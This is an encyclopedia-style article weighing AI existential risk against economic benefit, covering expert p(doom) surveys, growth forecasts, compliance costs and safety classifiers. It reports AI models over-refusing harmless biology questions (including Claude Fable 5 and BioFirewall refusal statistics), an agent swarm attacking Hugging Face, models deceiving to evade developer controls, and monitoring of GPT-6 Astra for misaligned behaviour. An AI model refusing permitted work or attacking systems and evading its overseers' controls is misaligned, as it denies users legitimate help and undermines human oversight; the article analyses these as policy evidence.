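# AI existential risk and economic benefit: shared measures and tradeoffs in AI policy

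## The two goals and when they conflict

Artificial intelligence (AI) policy is the set of laws, treaties, government programmes and company rules that govern how people build and use AI systems. It has two broad goals. One is to keep existential risk low, meaning the chance of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The other is economic benefit, meaning higher incomes, more output and better health. Governments, companies and researchers disagree about how large the danger is, how large the gains will be, and how much of one goal to give up for the other.

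A win-win measure lowers existential risk while maintaining or increasing economic benefit, compared with a stated baseline. For example, a cheap safety test would be a win-win if it also made hospitals more willing to buy AI products. A tradeoff requires giving up some of one goal to get more of the other. A ten-year halt to training new AI models would be a tradeoff if those models would have brought both danger and new medicines.

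### What makes a risk existential

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) uses the philosopher Toby Ord's definition of existential risks as those that "threaten the destruction of humanity's long-term potential". The definition covers extinction and also futures where people survive in a far worse condition and can never recover, for instance because an AI system has taken lasting control of important decisions. "P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the probability of disaster. Usage varies, but Growiec and Prettner note that the disaster meant is typically extinction within this century.

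These outcomes differ from other catastrophes because they are permanent. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study by MIT researchers in which 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk, uses a much lower threshold for catastrophe. The threshold is more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. The experts judged 18 of the 24 risks more than 10% likely to reach it by 2030. A million deaths is about one person in eight thousand, so these estimates have little bearing on the 10% figure often cited in news stories about extinction.

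Political disasters are harder to classify as catastrophic or existential. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts estimate a roughly 25% chance that, if AI progress is rapid, two more of the world's eight largest democracies will slide into authoritarianism by 2040. Most dictatorships in history have ended, so this could be a catastrophe from which countries recover, but it would be existential if AI surveillance made a regime impossible to remove.

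### What economic benefit covers

When economists say AI raises output, they may mean a one-time rise, after which output grows at its old rate, or a growth acceleration, in which the rate itself goes up and the gains compound. A one-time rise of 7% in an economy growing 2% a year brings it to that income about three and a half years sooner than it would otherwise get there. In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from Stanford's economic policy institute, SIEPR, the Stanford economist Charles Jones calculates that growth of 10% a year for 40 years would multiply incomes more than fiftyfold. Real income per person in the United States only doubled over the past 40 years.

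The output lost to a delay depends on whether AI raises output once or speeds up its growth. If AI brings a one-time rise of 7%, a year's delay loses 7% of one year's output and nothing afterwards. If AI lifts annual growth from 2% to 10%, a year's delay leaves output about 7% lower in every later year for as long as the fast growth lasts.

Health benefits need to be measured separately from economic output. A cheap drug that prevents heart disease may greatly improve people's lives while adding little to measured output. Extra income also matters less to people as they get richer, which is not obviously true of extra years of life. That is why Jones's models of how much extinction risk people would accept in return for AI's gains give far higher figures when AI cuts mortality than when it only raises income.

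### Growth forecasts

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) expects the world economy to grow 3.1% in 2026 and 3.4% in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *IMF says AI investment propping up global growth* (2026). Forecasts of how much AI will add to growth vary widely, and *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) lists several. The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu expects a total boost of around 1.25% over ten years, the bank Goldman Sachs has estimated 7% over ten years, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks growth could reach 30% a year by the end of this decade. The estimates from the IMF and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, reported in Financial Express' *How AI could boost global growth*, are near the low end.

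*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed academic economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and members of the public about the US economy. The median respondent in every group forecast growth of 2.5% a year, compared with official and private baselines of 2.0% in the medium run and 1.7% in the long run.

| Forecast | What AI does to growth | Output after ten years, against no AI boost |
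|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 1.25% extra in total | about 1% higher |
| IMF | up to 0.5 points a year | up to 5% higher |
| Goldman Sachs | 7% extra in total | 7% higher |
| Karger and colleagues (US) | 2.5% a year, against 1.7–2.0% | 5–8% higher, if AI explains the whole gap |
| OECD (member countries) | 0.4–1.2 points a year on productivity | 4–13% higher |
| Aschenbrenner | 30% a year | about 11 times as high |

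The last column is calculated by compounding, with 2% as the ordinary growth rate in Aschenbrenner's row. Five of the six forecasts fall between 1% and 13%, and Aschenbrenner's is far outside that range.

Estimates of how much AI could raise economic growth differ mostly in whether they assume human work remains a bottleneck. Growiec and Prettner explain that as long as production needs people for some tasks, each additional machine adds less output than the one before, because there are too few people to work alongside it. Long-run growth then has to come from making workers more productive. If machines can do every task better than people, an economy can grow by building more computers and robots, and its growth rate can rise towards the pace at which computing hardware accumulates, historically 20–30% a year. Growiec and Prettner assume that energy and other inputs keep up, and growth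 would be slower if they don't.

Most economists doubt some part of that chain. Karger and colleagues also asked economists what would happen if AI surpassed people at many cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Even then, the economists forecast annual growth of 3.5% by 2050, compared with 2.4% in 2025, according to the researchers' summary reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026). Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, an essay on the same survey, reports that the economists gave that rapid scenario a 14% probability.

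All of these numbers are uncertain. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares Acemoglu's forecast with one by the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who used the same formula but got a very different result because they made different assumptions. Measured results have done little to resolve the uncertainty so far. Era Dabla-Norris of the IMF told Reuters that the productivity gains visible economy-wide are much smaller than the scale of investment might suggest, and the OECD's chief economist, Stefano Scarpetta, pointed to a large gap between the businesses that could use AI and those that do.

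### Expert estimates of extinction risk

AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, published its fourth round in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian financial press, describes the method. In December 2024 the group wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues the year before. It received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580. Researchers gave a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3% for the chance that future AI advances cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. Across three versions of the question, 51% put the chance at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more.

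The median describes the typical respondent, but someone who thinks each respondent is equally likely to be right should use the mean, which is nearly twice as high because a minority gave very large numbers. In the previous round, in 2023, the median was 5% and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70% (Kauk, 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*).

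These figures are uncertain for several reasons. Nine in ten of the people AI Impacts invited did not answer. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, since those companies now publish less at the venues from which the group drew its list. Answers also depend heavily on wording. The same researchers gave 2042 as the year by which there is an even chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2098 when AI Impacts asked about automating every occupation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such framing effects and the selection of respondents among the known weaknesses of expert surveys. AI Impacts argues in its *FAQ* that misunderstandings about the method have led people to underrate the survey. Even a perfect sample would record opinions about an event that has never happened, so nobody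 can check how accurate forecasters have been about extinctions.

IDM reports that an earlier forecasting tournament put the chance of extinction from AI this century near 3%. Kauk notes that estimates from superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting events) and subject experts differ about tenfold on such questions. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* describes a Swedish newspaper's survey of 50 Nordic researchers. Three mathematics professors in Gothenburg answered 60–80%, some researchers called the evidence for a catastrophe very weak, and others thought nobody knew enough to give a number.

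Individual estimates range just as widely and often concern different events. Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction within the next decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists an estimate of about 50%, with no date, from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It also lists a reported estimate of 70% within three years from Marcus Williams of OpenAI, if there is neither regulation nor a coordinated slowdown. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, called 10% within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" and added that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

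The recurrence of 10% is weaker confirmation than it looks. Kauk put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models, whose median answer was also 10%, and concluded that the models were probably echoing published polls. People repeat the figure too, sometimes inaccurately. On TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, described the survey's median as a 10% chance that AI "kills us all", although the question also covered outcomes in which people survive but are disempowered. The surveys do support the more modest claim that many informed people think the danger is too large to ignore, though their estimates differ by a factor of ten or more.

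### The possibility frontier

Economists sort choices like these with a possibility frontier, the set of policies from which any gain on one goal requires a loss on the other. All the numbers in the following table are invented.

| Policy | Growth per year over the next ten years | Existential risk this century |
|---|---|---|
| A. Present course | 3.0% | 8% |
| B. Present course plus security and testing | 3.2% | 6% |
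| C. Security and testing plus slower development of the most capable models | 2.4% | 3% |
| D. A government licence for every AI product | 2.0% | 5% |

Moving from A to B or from D to C is a win-win because it raises growth and lowers risk. Moving from B to C is a tradeoff because it cuts risk by three percentage points but lowers growth by 0.8 points a year, which would leave output about 7.5% lower after ten years. Moving from A to D also trades growth for safety, but D is a poor choice because C has less risk and more growth. B and C therefore form the frontier, and A and D lie inside it. Two politicians who argue only about A and D will believe that the tradeoff is unavoidable, even though each could choose a policy with more growth and less risk.

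Whether a policy is a win-win or a tradeoff depends on the baseline. B is a win-win for a country on course A, but a country that has already adopted C would accept more danger for more growth by switching to B. A policy can also serve both goals and still hurt somebody, such as the company that pays for the tests.

Suppose a sceptic thinks every risk figure in the table is ten times too high. B still beats A on both counts, with a risk of 0.6% against 0.8%. But moving from B to C now removes only 0.3 points of risk for the same loss of growth, so the sceptic may well refuse it while a more worried colleague insists on it. Disagreement about the size of the danger matters most when reducing risk means giving up growth. Their agreement on B also depends on both believing that testing does not slow growth. If the sceptic thinks testing lowers growth by even a tenth of a point, B becomes a tradeoff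 too, and they are back to arguing about how much growth to give up for safety.

The frontier can also move. If researchers found a safety technique that allowed 3.1% growth at 3% risk, C would no longer be on the frontier, because the new policy would have the same risk and far more growth.

### Why growth and danger tend to go together

The same property of AI may drive both growth and risk, although the table lists them in separate columns. Jones suggests in SIEPR's article that the world in which AI raises growth enormously may also be the one in which the existential risks are real: "Maybe those two things go together." His account of growth depends on AI systems that produce new ideas and that people can copy by the million. Those copies could find cures, but they could also design weapons or pursue aims that nobody gave them.

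Growiec and Prettner argue that growth takes off only once people stop being the bottleneck, and that slow human decisions are one such bottleneck. They expect firms that let AI decide to undercut firms that keep a person in charge, so competition pushes all firms towards handing decisions over. Removing this limit on growth therefore also removes human control. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), 20 of the 25 AI researchers interviewed named a related step, the automation of AI research, among the most severe and urgent risks. Many forecasts of explosive growth also rely on automated research.

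If this is right, a person's estimates of growth and danger should roughly match. Someone who expects AI to add 1% to output over a decade has little reason to fear that it will take over the world, but a forecast of 30% growth makes the danger hard to dismiss. The link is loose, however, because growth requires thousands of businesses to adopt AI, reorganise their work and find enough electricity, while a single laboratory might be enough to produce a dangerous system. The danger could therefore come years before the boom. This could happen in the world forecast by the economists who expect only 3.5% growth even after rapid AI progress.

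### Positions in late 2026

Americans largely want both goals. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a poll in which 64% said AI is moving too fast and about eight in ten called it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control, while most also rated economic growth highly important. Leaders of the companies building the most capable models have asked for a slower pace so that regulation can catch up, even as OpenAI and Anthropic prepare to sell shares. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) observes that the valuations for those sales reward speed. President Donald Trump refuses to slow development because he fears that China would gain an advantage. TVW reports that Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has argued that the risk of an unstoppable AI takeover is overblown.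 He sees the biggest danger in "capture and centralized control of AI", because all the information people take in will pass through AI.

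## Measures that serve both goals, and what the others cost

A win-win measure lowers existential risk (R) without lowering economic benefit (E). E must exclude the value of avoiding extinction. Otherwise any measure that reduced R enough would count as an economic gain, and someone very afraid of AI could call a fifty-year ban a win-win. E does include the value of preventing smaller losses. If a security rule prevents a hack that would have cost a hospital $5 million, the economy is $5 million better off even if AI never threatens anyone's survival.

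With E measured this way, someone who thinks existential risk is zero loses nothing by accepting a win-win. People often use "win-win" more loosely, for measures that such a person could reasonably oppose.

### Measures that only look like win-wins

A measure can bring larger gains than losses overall and still leave some people worse off. If mandatory testing wins AI companies $50 million in new hospital contracts and costs small developers $10 million in fees, total benefit rises by $40 million. The measure can therefore meet the definition even though the small developers lose money. It would be a Pareto improvement, meaning that at least one party gains and nobody loses, only if somebody paid the small developers back.

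Cheap insurance lowers E a little to lower R a lot. A measure that cost 0.01% of output and removed one percentage point of extinction risk would be a bargain for almost anyone who believed both numbers. It is still a tradeoff, and someone who thinks it would remove only a millionth of a point may not find it worth the cost.

Other measures seem to have no downside because the losses fall on someone else. If an AI company adds a filter that blocks questions about viruses, its own finances may hardly change, but a vaccine researcher whose questions are blocked might lose a week finding the answers elsewhere. That week is part of E even though nobody is charged for it.

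### Four tests

A measure's estimated costs and benefits depend on the baseline, which can be what the law now requires, what companies now do, or what they would do next year without the measure. If every company already tests its models, a law requiring tests costs almost nothing and lowers risk very little, but it still prevents companies from dropping the tests when money runs short.

The costs of a measure include those to customers, taxpayers, researchers and rival firms, as well as to the company that has to comply.

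A measure can be a tradeoff over a month but serve both goals over five years. A company that stops work for two weeks to fix its security loses output now, while the break-ins it avoids might have come years later.

Most measures in this field cost almost nothing up to some level of strictness and a lot beyond it, so whether testing, for example, serves both goals depends on how much testing is required. Filing a one-page form after a serious accident costs almost nothing, but keeping a public log of every malfunction, updated daily, would be expensive and would help attackers find weaknesses.

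### What companies pay to comply

Arguments about cost centre on three sets of rules for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. The European Union's AI Act sets safety duties for companies that use more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train a model for the EU market. Companies can show that they meet these duties by following the EU's code of practice, which covers model evaluation, safety and security, internal governance and incident reporting, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A company that declines to sign the code, as Meta did, has to prove compliance in another way. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. New York's RAISE Act has not yet taken effect. Morrison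 Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* advises companies to prepare a safety framework, review it at least yearly and set up a process for reporting serious incidents.

The EU code contains no cost estimate. On cost, *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act* quotes only the code's remark that handling the largest risks "merits significant investment of time and resources". The nearest published figure is in The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), which estimated the cost of complying with an earlier, stricter draft from the European Parliament. The think tank assumed that each new model would need five extra staff on San Francisco salaries for three months, an outside evaluation, technical documentation and a quality management system. It then expressed the total as a share of the investment needed to build the model.

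| Computing used in training | Investment per model | Compliance cost | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | €61 million | about €0.8 million | 1.34% |
| 10²⁵ operations | €234 million | about €1.0 million | 0.42% |
| GPT-4 (about 2 × 10²⁵) | €457 million | about €1.0 million | 0.22% |
| 10²⁶ operations | €1,993 million | about €1.4 million | 0.07% |

The percentage falls because compliance costs rise slowly while investment rises about thirtyfold. The percentages are also lower because The Future Society counted the full price of the chips, which a company can reuse for its next model. Compliance would be a larger share of the cost of a single model. The Future Society was also campaigning for tougher rules at the time. Neither point changes the conclusion much for the biggest developers, since even five times the GPT-4 figure would be about 1%.

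Estimates for smaller projects are much higher as a share of spending. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports a European Commission estimate that the AI Act would add 6–10% to investment in "high-risk" systems, those used in sensitive settings such as hiring, and an earlier study's estimate of up to 17% of development costs. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites costs of up to €400,000 per system, which is 17% of a €2.4 million project but less than 0.1% of The Future Society's estimate of GPT-4's cost. The 17% that critics quote and the 0.07% that supporters quote can both be right because they apply to companies of different sizes.

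In *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, Will Rinehart (2025) asked several language models to read the bill and estimate how many hours a frontier developer would need to comply. Their estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 in each later year. Rinehart, who writes for the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, takes the wide range as a sign that the burden is unpredictable, but even the highest estimate is small for the companies concerned. AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US* reproduces a California estimate that values a lawyer's time at about $100 an hour, which would make 2,810 hours worth roughly $280,000. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent $9.7 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. Even at $1,000 an hour, compliance would cost only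 about 0.03% of that.

These hours are language models' guesses about a June 2025 draft that New York later amended, and they are not based on any company's records. The California Legislature's analysis of SB 53 covers the state's own spending, such as the "unknown but potentially significant" cost of running a public computing cluster called CalCompute, and includes no figure for companies.

The rules are cheap partly because companies already do much of what they require. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* compared a draft of the code with the public documents of more than a dozen companies and found relevant passages from at least five of them for most of the safety measures. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, likewise finds that the laws that passed mirror existing industry practice. Rules like these therefore add little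 cost and little safety at companies that were already careful. They mainly affect companies that were not, or that might later give up the practice.

Signatures on the EU code are weaker evidence than they seem that AI rules don't hurt business. The RAISE Act's sponsors argue in the New York State Senate's *Europe's New AI Rules Make Clear—the RAISE Act is Feasible and Necessary* (2025) that dozens of developers' decision to sign disproves the claim that such rules are bad for business. But companies had to choose between signing, proving compliance some other way and leaving the European market, so their choice shows only that the code was less burdensome to them than the alternatives. Miles Brundage, in *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, concluded more cautiously that big companies could mostly meet even the most demanding requirements.

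Paperwork costs may also fall. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* predicts that AI systems will run evaluations, write up the results, watch for incidents and notify regulators. A legislature could write a duty that takes effect only once software can do most of the compliance work. Automation would not lower the cost of holding back a model that fails its tests.

### Where each measure starts to cost

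Incident reporting is cheap when few events qualify. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) lists the events that SB 53 covers:

- theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls in a way that raises catastrophic risk.

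Companies normally have 15 days to report. The reports are exempt from public records laws, and the state publishes anonymised yearly summaries so that other companies can learn from them without seeing anyone's trade secrets.

Most of the incidents on SB 53's list are reportable only if someone is hurt. In 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, treats the attack as a warning that a more capable swarm could do catastrophic damage. Under SB 53 such an attack would probably be reportable only through the item on deception. A rule that covered near misses would teach regulators more, but it would also produce many more reports. Shorter deadlines also add to the burden on companies. Future of Privacy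 Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that New York allows 72 hours from when a company has a "reasonable belief" that an incident has happened, so the company may have to report before its engineers understand what went wrong.

Companies have good commercial reasons to protect model weights, because a thief gets for free what was very expensive to make. Thieves could also strip out the safeguards, so securing the weights serves both goals. But security can slow research. Many of the controls that keep thieves out also help contain a misbehaving model, and after the Hugging Face attack OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks to improve isolation, network controls and monitoring. It held back some larger training runs for longer. OpenAI does not say what the pause cost. For scale, Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing for research and development in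 2025, or about $160 million every two weeks. The real loss would be smaller, since idle chips can do other work. The strictest way to protect weights is never to publish them, which would end the business of everyone who builds products on models that anyone can download.

Testers' salaries are a small part of the cost of pre-release testing. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, observes that all the major companies already test their models before release, but he doubts that the tests have "teeth". A test that can never stop a release costs little, and it lowers risk only through what the company learns from it. If a test can stop a release, it may also delay sales. For a new model that would earn a tenth of Anthropic's 2025 revenue of $4.5 billion in a year, each week's delay would postpone almost $9 million in sales. That is roughly ten times the total compliance cost The Future Society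 gives for a model at the bottom of its range.

Audits let outsiders check a company's claims about its safety. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines them as rigorous third-party evaluation of a company's systems and practices, and verification of its claims, with "deep, secure access to non-public information". Customers who can rely on a good audit do not have to repeat the checks, which is an economic gain. The access makes audits expensive. Amodei has promised that Anthropic will give outside evaluators "employee-like access", and OpenAI has made a similar commitment, but Mowshowitz reports that neither company has fully delivered it, because both have intellectual property to hide and the arrangements are expensive and annoying. According to the law firm ZwillGen, SB 53 leaves out the annual third-party audits that its vetoed predecessor, SB 1047, would have required.

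*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) makes the common argument that such costs are acceptable because only a few well-funded developers would have to write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. The costs remain, though, and Rinehart's complaint about duplication still applies. If a model passes a thorough audit, a separate test of whether its release is "reasonable" may add legal fees without adding safety.

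Public funding of safety research moves the cost to taxpayers. The argument for it is that one company's safety discovery can protect everyone, so each company has an incentive to wait for others to pay. Safety research also uses chips that could do other work. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that starts with 50% of its computing power in capability research, 45% serving customers and 5% in safety research, and takes 18 months to reach AI that outperforms top human experts. Raising the safety share to about 15% by taking computing power from customers reduces the value of the services they receive in that period by 11.5%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 58%, or to 51% if the company does more of the safety work early. The 75% is Gan's assumption. If it were 25%, the best schedule would cut it to 14%.

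Taking the computing power from capability research would spare customers at first but delay the better models they would get later. Gan finds that whether it is cheaper to take it from research or from customers depends largely on how much of the company's computing already goes to research. Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 show that at most 27% of its spending on computing went to serving paying customers, which in Gan's model would make slowing capability research cheaper. In 2025 the share was at most 38%, which would have made taking computing power from customers cheaper by a narrow margin.

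### What safeguards cost in computing power and refused requests

Some safety measures require extra computing power every time someone uses a model. Anthropic, for example, screens Claude's conversations with classifiers, smaller models that look for dangerous requests and replies. The classifiers also sometimes block harmless questions. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first version raised computing costs by 23.7% and the refusal rate on harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points, or about one more refusal per 260 harmless queries.

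The 23.7% computing figure is calculated from text lengths. Researchers sampled 1,000 exchanges from Claude's website and counted how much text each classifier would have to read and write, according to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). They assumed an efficient setup that stores repeated instructions instead of processing them again, so a less efficient system would need more computing. *Constitutional Classifiers* treats the extra expense as insignificant, but Anthropic's later account lists it as a tradeoff that made the models more expensive to use.

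Anthropic's newer system uses very little computing power to check every conversation and sends only suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. *Exstill* (2026) summarises Anthropic's results as a computing overhead of roughly 1% and, over a month, wrong refusals of 0.05% of harmless queries. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the system's research paper, reports a fortyfold reduction in computing power relative to a classifier that reads every exchange in full, not relative to the 2025 version.

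Anthropic spent $2.7 billion running its models for users in 2025, according to Epoch AI. An overhead of 23.7% on that sum would be about $640 million, and 1% would be $27 million. A better design therefore nearly eliminated a substantial cost within about a year. Other safeguards remain expensive. OpenAI monitors its GPT-6 Astra model for misbehaviour whenever outside customers have it use software tools, and says only that this comes "with significant compute cost".

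Average refusal rates don't show which users the refusals hinder. *BioFirewall* (2026), a paper on biosecurity screening, tested how often three Claude models refused to engage with harmless biological sequences and with toxin sequences.

| Model | Harmless sequences refused | Toxin sequences refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.6% | 76.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 37.6% | 82.8% |

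A system that refused 37.6% of harmless queries about biological sequences could have an overall refusal rate of only 0.05% if such queries were one in 750. The 37.6% rate is the one that matters to a biologist. AI could bring some of its largest health benefits through biology, so refusals there may sacrifice far more benefit than their share of traffic suggests.

The table also shows that a strict filter can make relatively few wrong refusals. Sonnet 5 refused harmless sequences almost six times as often as Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5's higher refusal rate for toxins may be due to chance, because the confidence intervals overlap. If so, its users get many more wrong refusals and no extra protection. Haiku 4.5 provides no protection through refusals.

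Public users ran into the same problem with Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* found that asking "What is protein?" made the system switch the user to a weaker model. NDTV Profit's *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly* (2026) reports that the model refused to answer users' basic biology questions and that some of those users threatened to cancel their subscriptions. By August, Anthropic had cut the biology blocks by about 85%, according to Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The company still barred work in fields such as virology and toxicology, where the same knowledge can help both doctors and attackers.

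If the blocks Anthropic removed protected nobody, removing them brought benefits without reducing safety. The remaining blocks are a tradeoff because they also hinder legitimate virologists.

### Does safety pay for itself?

A cheap safeguard can be worth its cost to society even if the risk of extinction is left out of the calculation. Amodei worries that within a year a swarm of misaligned agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. For a disaster that would cost $100 billion, a safeguard that costs $27 million a year breaks even if it lowers the yearly chance by 0.027 percentage points, or about one in 3,700. At $640 million a year, it would have to lower the chance by 0.64 points. Someone who thinks such an attack is quite unlikely could accept the safeguard at $27 million but not at $640 million.

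The company that buys a safeguard pays its full cost, but most of the losses it prevents would have fallen on hospitals, banks and other businesses. Unless customers reward the company or courts would make it pay for the damage, it will spend too little on safety, even when the total benefits exceed the cost. This is the strongest economic reason for a rule that binds all developers, and it does not depend on believing that AI could kill everyone.

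It is unclear whether customers would reward safer AI. The Future Society reports a concern that poor guarantees of reliability could undermine trust and hold back businesses that build on AI models. That is plausible, since many firms that could use AI still don't. But opinion polls that find worry about AI don't show what people will buy, and a company may be slow to adopt AI because of its old software, staff or budget. The reaction to Fable 5 suggests that customers may not reward safety, although angry posts on social media are not a representative sample of customers. People may want AI to be safe in general and still resent a filter that blocks their own question.

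Fable 5 also shows why the baseline matters. It uses the same underlying model as Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had decided not to release to the public because it was so good at hacking. Anthropic told users that broad safeguards let it offer Mythos-level abilities sooner. Compared with an unfiltered release, the filters lower risk and make the model less useful. Compared with no release, a filtered release gives people a better tool and probably adds some risk, because filters make mistakes. The filtered release is a tradeoff against either baseline, though the company and most of its customers may prefer it to both alternatives.

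### Competing on safety

Anthropic's answer to weak incentives is the "race to the top". Amodei says the aim is to show that a company can build carefully and succeed commercially, and to make safety "something on which AI companies compete". If a good practice attracts staff or customers to one company, its rivals have a reason to copy it.

Amodei's best evidence concerns recruitment. In a follow-up essay quoted by Mowshowitz, he says that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that once a few have done so, other companies almost always become much more interested in that practice, and that something similar sometimes happens with customers or the press. OpenAI's promise to admit outside evaluators after Anthropic did so fits this account, though the Hugging Face attack had also given OpenAI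 a reason to make that promise.

Competition for recruits and customers works best for safety measures that they can see and that benefit them directly. A bank gains from a model that keeps its data private, so it will pay for privacy. It gains almost nothing extra from buying the model least likely to cause human extinction, because extinction would affect every company's customers equally. Competition can therefore improve reliability and security while giving developers little commercial reason to reduce the largest danger.

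There is also little sign that it has changed the balance of spending. Parmy Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, roughly estimated staffing and concluded that investment in safety roles looks negligible beside spending on more powerful models. Headcounts leave out computing power and safety work by people with other job titles, so the true share is probably higher. Amodei says that Anthropic has at times given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead for its mission. If so, safety did not pay for itself on those occasions, at least not within a period he could measure.

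Mowshowitz's more basic objection is that Anthropic has to stay near the front to set an example, and its presence there pushes rivals to move faster. He thinks this is not worth it because even Anthropic's standards are "woefully inadequate". He also suspects that some applicants praise a safety practice mainly because they want the job. It is hard to establish how much Anthropic has sped up its rivals, since OpenAI and Google would have competed with each other anyway. By September 2026 Amodei had concluded that competition on safety was not enough and that companies should also slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work could keep up.

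### Safety research that speeds up capabilities

A measure that raises E is not a win-win unless it also lowers R. Critics of AI safety research often argue that it brings the danger closer by making AI more powerful or easier to sell. A familiar example is training models on human ratings of their answers. Researchers developed the method partly to make AI follow people's intentions, but it also helped turn language models into popular products.

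Such spillover outweighs the benefit for some projects but not others, depending on how much sooner it makes a dangerous capability arrive. Suppose that the danger depends on how much safety knowledge exists when the capability arrives, and that researchers add r units of knowledge each year. A project that contributes a units but brings the capability forward by t years changes the final stock by a − rt. If r is 4 and the project contributes 2 units, an acceleration of three months loses 1 unit and leaves the world safer, while an acceleration of a year loses 4 units and leaves it more dangerous.

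Gan's model is the most detailed recent analysis of how spillover affects policy. Spillover occurs when safety research also advances capabilities. In the model, a regulator must choose a fixed division of computing power before knowing which of 13 possible versions of safety research is true. In the ten versions without spillover, committing early adds at most 0.15 percentage points to catastrophe risk under the main budget. If the regulator does not know whether there is spillover, committing early can add as much as 5.9 points when customers can use all the computing power that capability research eventually frees.

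The penalty arises because safety research that also improves capabilities causes less delay and smaller losses for customers, so a regulator who knew about the spillover would choose more of it. This argument for more safety research depends on a regulator who limits the total loss and puts any savings toward safety. Without a regulator, competing companies might use the savings to go faster, as critics fear. Gan's numbers also come from simulation, and nobody has measured how much real safety research speeds up AI.

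Company reports are consistent with both views. OpenAI says that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra triggered about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its earlier model Sol. So a stronger model can also be better behaved, at least by its developer's count. But fewer flags per task may not mean less harm if people give the model more tasks and each failure can do more damage. Work that makes a training run safer can also allow it to go ahead. OpenAI restarted a large run in August once new safety and security requirements were in place.

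One reply to the critics is that advances in capabilities also help safety research. Amodei argues that slowing down in 2023 made little sense because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about deception or loss of control, whereas today's are "an almost endless gold mine of insight". If he is right, r has gone up. Safety researchers now learn more each month, so they also lose more learning with each month lost to spillover.

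The risk of spillover also differs between kinds of work. Developers learn little about building stronger models from incident reports, audits and protection of weights, but a good deal from research on making models follow instructions. That research may still be worth doing if it contributes enough to safety. In Gan's model, knowing whether safety research spills over is more valuable than knowing whether it is unusually unproductive. He also notes that safety research is hard to tell apart from capability research, so a government that funds "safety" by its label may also fund a good deal of capability research.

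## Agreeing on a measure for different reasons

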